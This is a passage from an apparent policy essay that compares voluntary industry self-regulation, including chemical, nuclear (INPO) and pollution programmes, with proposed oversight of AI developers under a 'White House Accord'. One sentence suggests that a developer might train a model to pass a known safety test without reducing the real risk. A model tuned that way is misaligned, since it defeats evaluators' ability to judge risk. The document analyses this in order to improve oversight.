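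The same two economists found a much better result for accidents, estimating in a companion paper that Responsible Care reduced their likelihood at members' plants by more than two-thirds. An accident can stop production and injure a company's own workers, whereas steady pollution costs the company much less. AI developers may likewise work hard to prevent failures that would embarrass them or drive away customers, but do less about risks that fall mainly on strangers.

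Like members of Responsible Care, participants in the US Department of Energy's voluntary register of greenhouse gases fell behind. Griffiths and colleagues cite a study in which participants' emissions rose while non-participants' fell. Joining may sometimes let companies look responsible without making costly changes.

### Nuclear operators who inspected each other

American nuclear companies built a stronger system after the accident at the Three Mile Island power station in March 1979. That December they set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every company that ran a commercial reactor joined. *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees 1994) explains that they were willing to let their competitors' engineers inspect them because another serious accident anywhere could have turned the public against all of them.

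INPO sends a team to each plant about every two years. The team watches people work, grades the plant and reports to its managers. The reports are confidential, but chief executives learn one another's grades at a private annual meeting, and a good grade can lower a plant's insurance premium. The inspectors include engineers on loan from other plants, who know what to look for and take what they learn back to their own plants.

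Peer pressure wasn't always enough. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting its owner to make the necessary changes. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then took its criticism to the company's board, and top executives left. Rees concluded that INPO's authority depended partly on the regulator behind it. Managers listened to INPO's private criticism because they knew the regulator could act if they ignored it. This resembles Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid, with the industry's own inspectors on the lower levels.

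Safety indicators improved greatly. A typical reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns in 1980 and fewer than two a year by the early 1990s. But it's hard to say how much of this was due to INPO. Because every operator was a member, selection isn't a problem, but there are also no non-members to compare with. The regulator also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and operators were gaining experience. Rees relied on interviews and the institute's history, which can show how the system worked but can't measure its effect.

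### When do firms follow through?

In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) studied American industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003, some of which had committed to find, report and correct their own violations. Facilities that had made this commitment were more likely to follow through if regulators closely watched them and their competitors. They were less likely to if they had committed under an explicit threat of punishment or had a poor compliance record.

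The finding about surveillance fits the basic model, in which a higher q makes a promise easier to sustain. The finding about threats is harder to reconcile with it. A threat may replace managers' sense of duty with grudging compliance, much as Braithwaite found among managers whom inspectors treated as cheats. Or firms that sign only under threat may have been less willing from the start. Either way, an AI regulator might do better to inspect often and keep its penalties in the background than to open with an ultimatum.

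An Ohio programme also suggests that attention matters. In September 2007 the state's environmental agency invited 100 of its largest polluters to join the Tox-Minus Initiative and set their own five-year goals for reducing toxic releases. It offered publicity and technical advice, and promised that its advisers would not tell inspectors anything they learned on a visit. Of the invited facilities, 44 joined, along with nine others. All 53 provided information for the first progress report, but only 42 did for the second.

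Griffiths and colleagues matched participants with similar facilities and compared their emissions before and after. They found that air emissions fell significantly after a facility was invited, whether or not it joined. The invitation may have warned facilities that the state was watching. Some of the fall could also be a statistical effect, because the agency had picked facilities with very high emissions in 2005, and unusually high figures tend to come down on their own. Participants reduced emissions covered by the Clean Air Act significantly more than non-participants, which suggests that the voluntary programme worked best where a law already applied.

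If the same is true of AI, a public request from the government might influence even developers that refuse to sign anything. The number of signatories would then be a poor measure of a programme's effect, and comparing signatories with non-signatories could make an effective programme look useless.

### How similar is AI?

The older bargains took place in industries that mostly changed slowly and were easier to measure.

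| Bargain | What outsiders could measure | Number of firms | Pace of change | How much the state needed them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British energy agreements | Energy use and output | Many firms in 44 industries | Slow | Little for any one plant, though it feared losing industry abroad |
| 33/50 | Toxic releases that firms had to report | About 1,300 members | Slow | Little for any one firm |
| European car makers' promise | Emissions in a standard test | A few large groups | Several years per car model | A great deal, for jobs |
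| Responsible Care | Releases and accidents, but not use of the codes | Fewer than 200 members | Slow | Little for any one firm |
| INPO | Shutdowns, breakdowns and inspectors' findings | About 50 at first | Very slow | Moderately, for electricity |
| White House Accord | Dates and documents, but not the risk itself | Six | A major release about every ten weeks at OpenAI | Heavily in defence, less where rivals sell similar models |

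AI differs from these industries most in how hard its risks are to measure. A car maker that misses its target by 14 grams can't hide it for long, but there is no agreed unit for the risk that a model will help someone build a biological weapon. A government can still tie its support to things it can count, such as days of access for testers or hours taken to report an incident. However, the British agreements and the European emissions tests both show that companies can meet numerical targets without changing much that matters. A developer might similarly train a model to pass a known safety test.

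The American pollution programmes are a better precedent for gathering evidence. Researchers could debate 33/50 and Responsible Care in such detail because the law required members and non-members to report their releases in the same way. California's requirement that AI developers report critical safety incidents could provide similar evidence on a smaller scale. It would be more useful if it also covered near misses, since serious incidents are too rare to show which developers are careful.

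Collective targets would work badly for AI safety. Britain could reasonably excuse a plant whose industry had met its target, because a ton of carbon saved at one factory makes up for a ton emitted at another. But if one AI developer releases a dangerous model, the care taken by five others can't make up for it. The car makers' experience also supports individual targets, since emissions fell faster once each company had its own.

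AI develops so quickly that slow penalties would be even weaker than they were for cars. Britain checked its agreements every two years, and a developer working at OpenAI's pace would make about ten major releases in that time. Benefits can also fade within two years. Griffiths and colleagues cite research showing that members of Climate Wise, an American energy programme, improved at first but lost their advantage after one or two years. Support that an official can suspend within weeks therefore suits AI better than a law that takes a decade to introduce.

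The small number of leading developers is an advantage, because a regulator can know each of them well. It also makes something like INPO possible, and the Accord's signatories have already agreed to meet regularly to work out common standards. Like the nuclear operators, they have some shared interest in safety, since a disaster caused by one developer could bring strict laws for all. But most American electricity companies in the 1980s were local monopolies, so they could explain a safety problem to one another without losing customers, while an AI developer that did so might help a rival launch first.

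Government dependence on the firms affected the British bargain more than the nuclear one. British officials were lenient with energy-intensive companies because they feared foreign competition, and the evidence suggests they worried too much. American officials make a similar argument about AI and China. The British result is only weak evidence against it, because a modest energy tax is a much smaller burden than holding back a leading model. The nuclear regulator could close Peach Bottom because other power stations could supply the plant's customers. A government could more easily suspend an AI developer if it had a second supplier ready.

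An AI version of INPO would also need a regulator like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which closed Peach Bottom. The commission had clear legal power to shut an unsafe plant, and every operator knew that before joining INPO. The Commerce Department came closest to this role in AI in June 2026, when it restricted two of Anthropic's models, but it relied on export law whose reach is in doubt.
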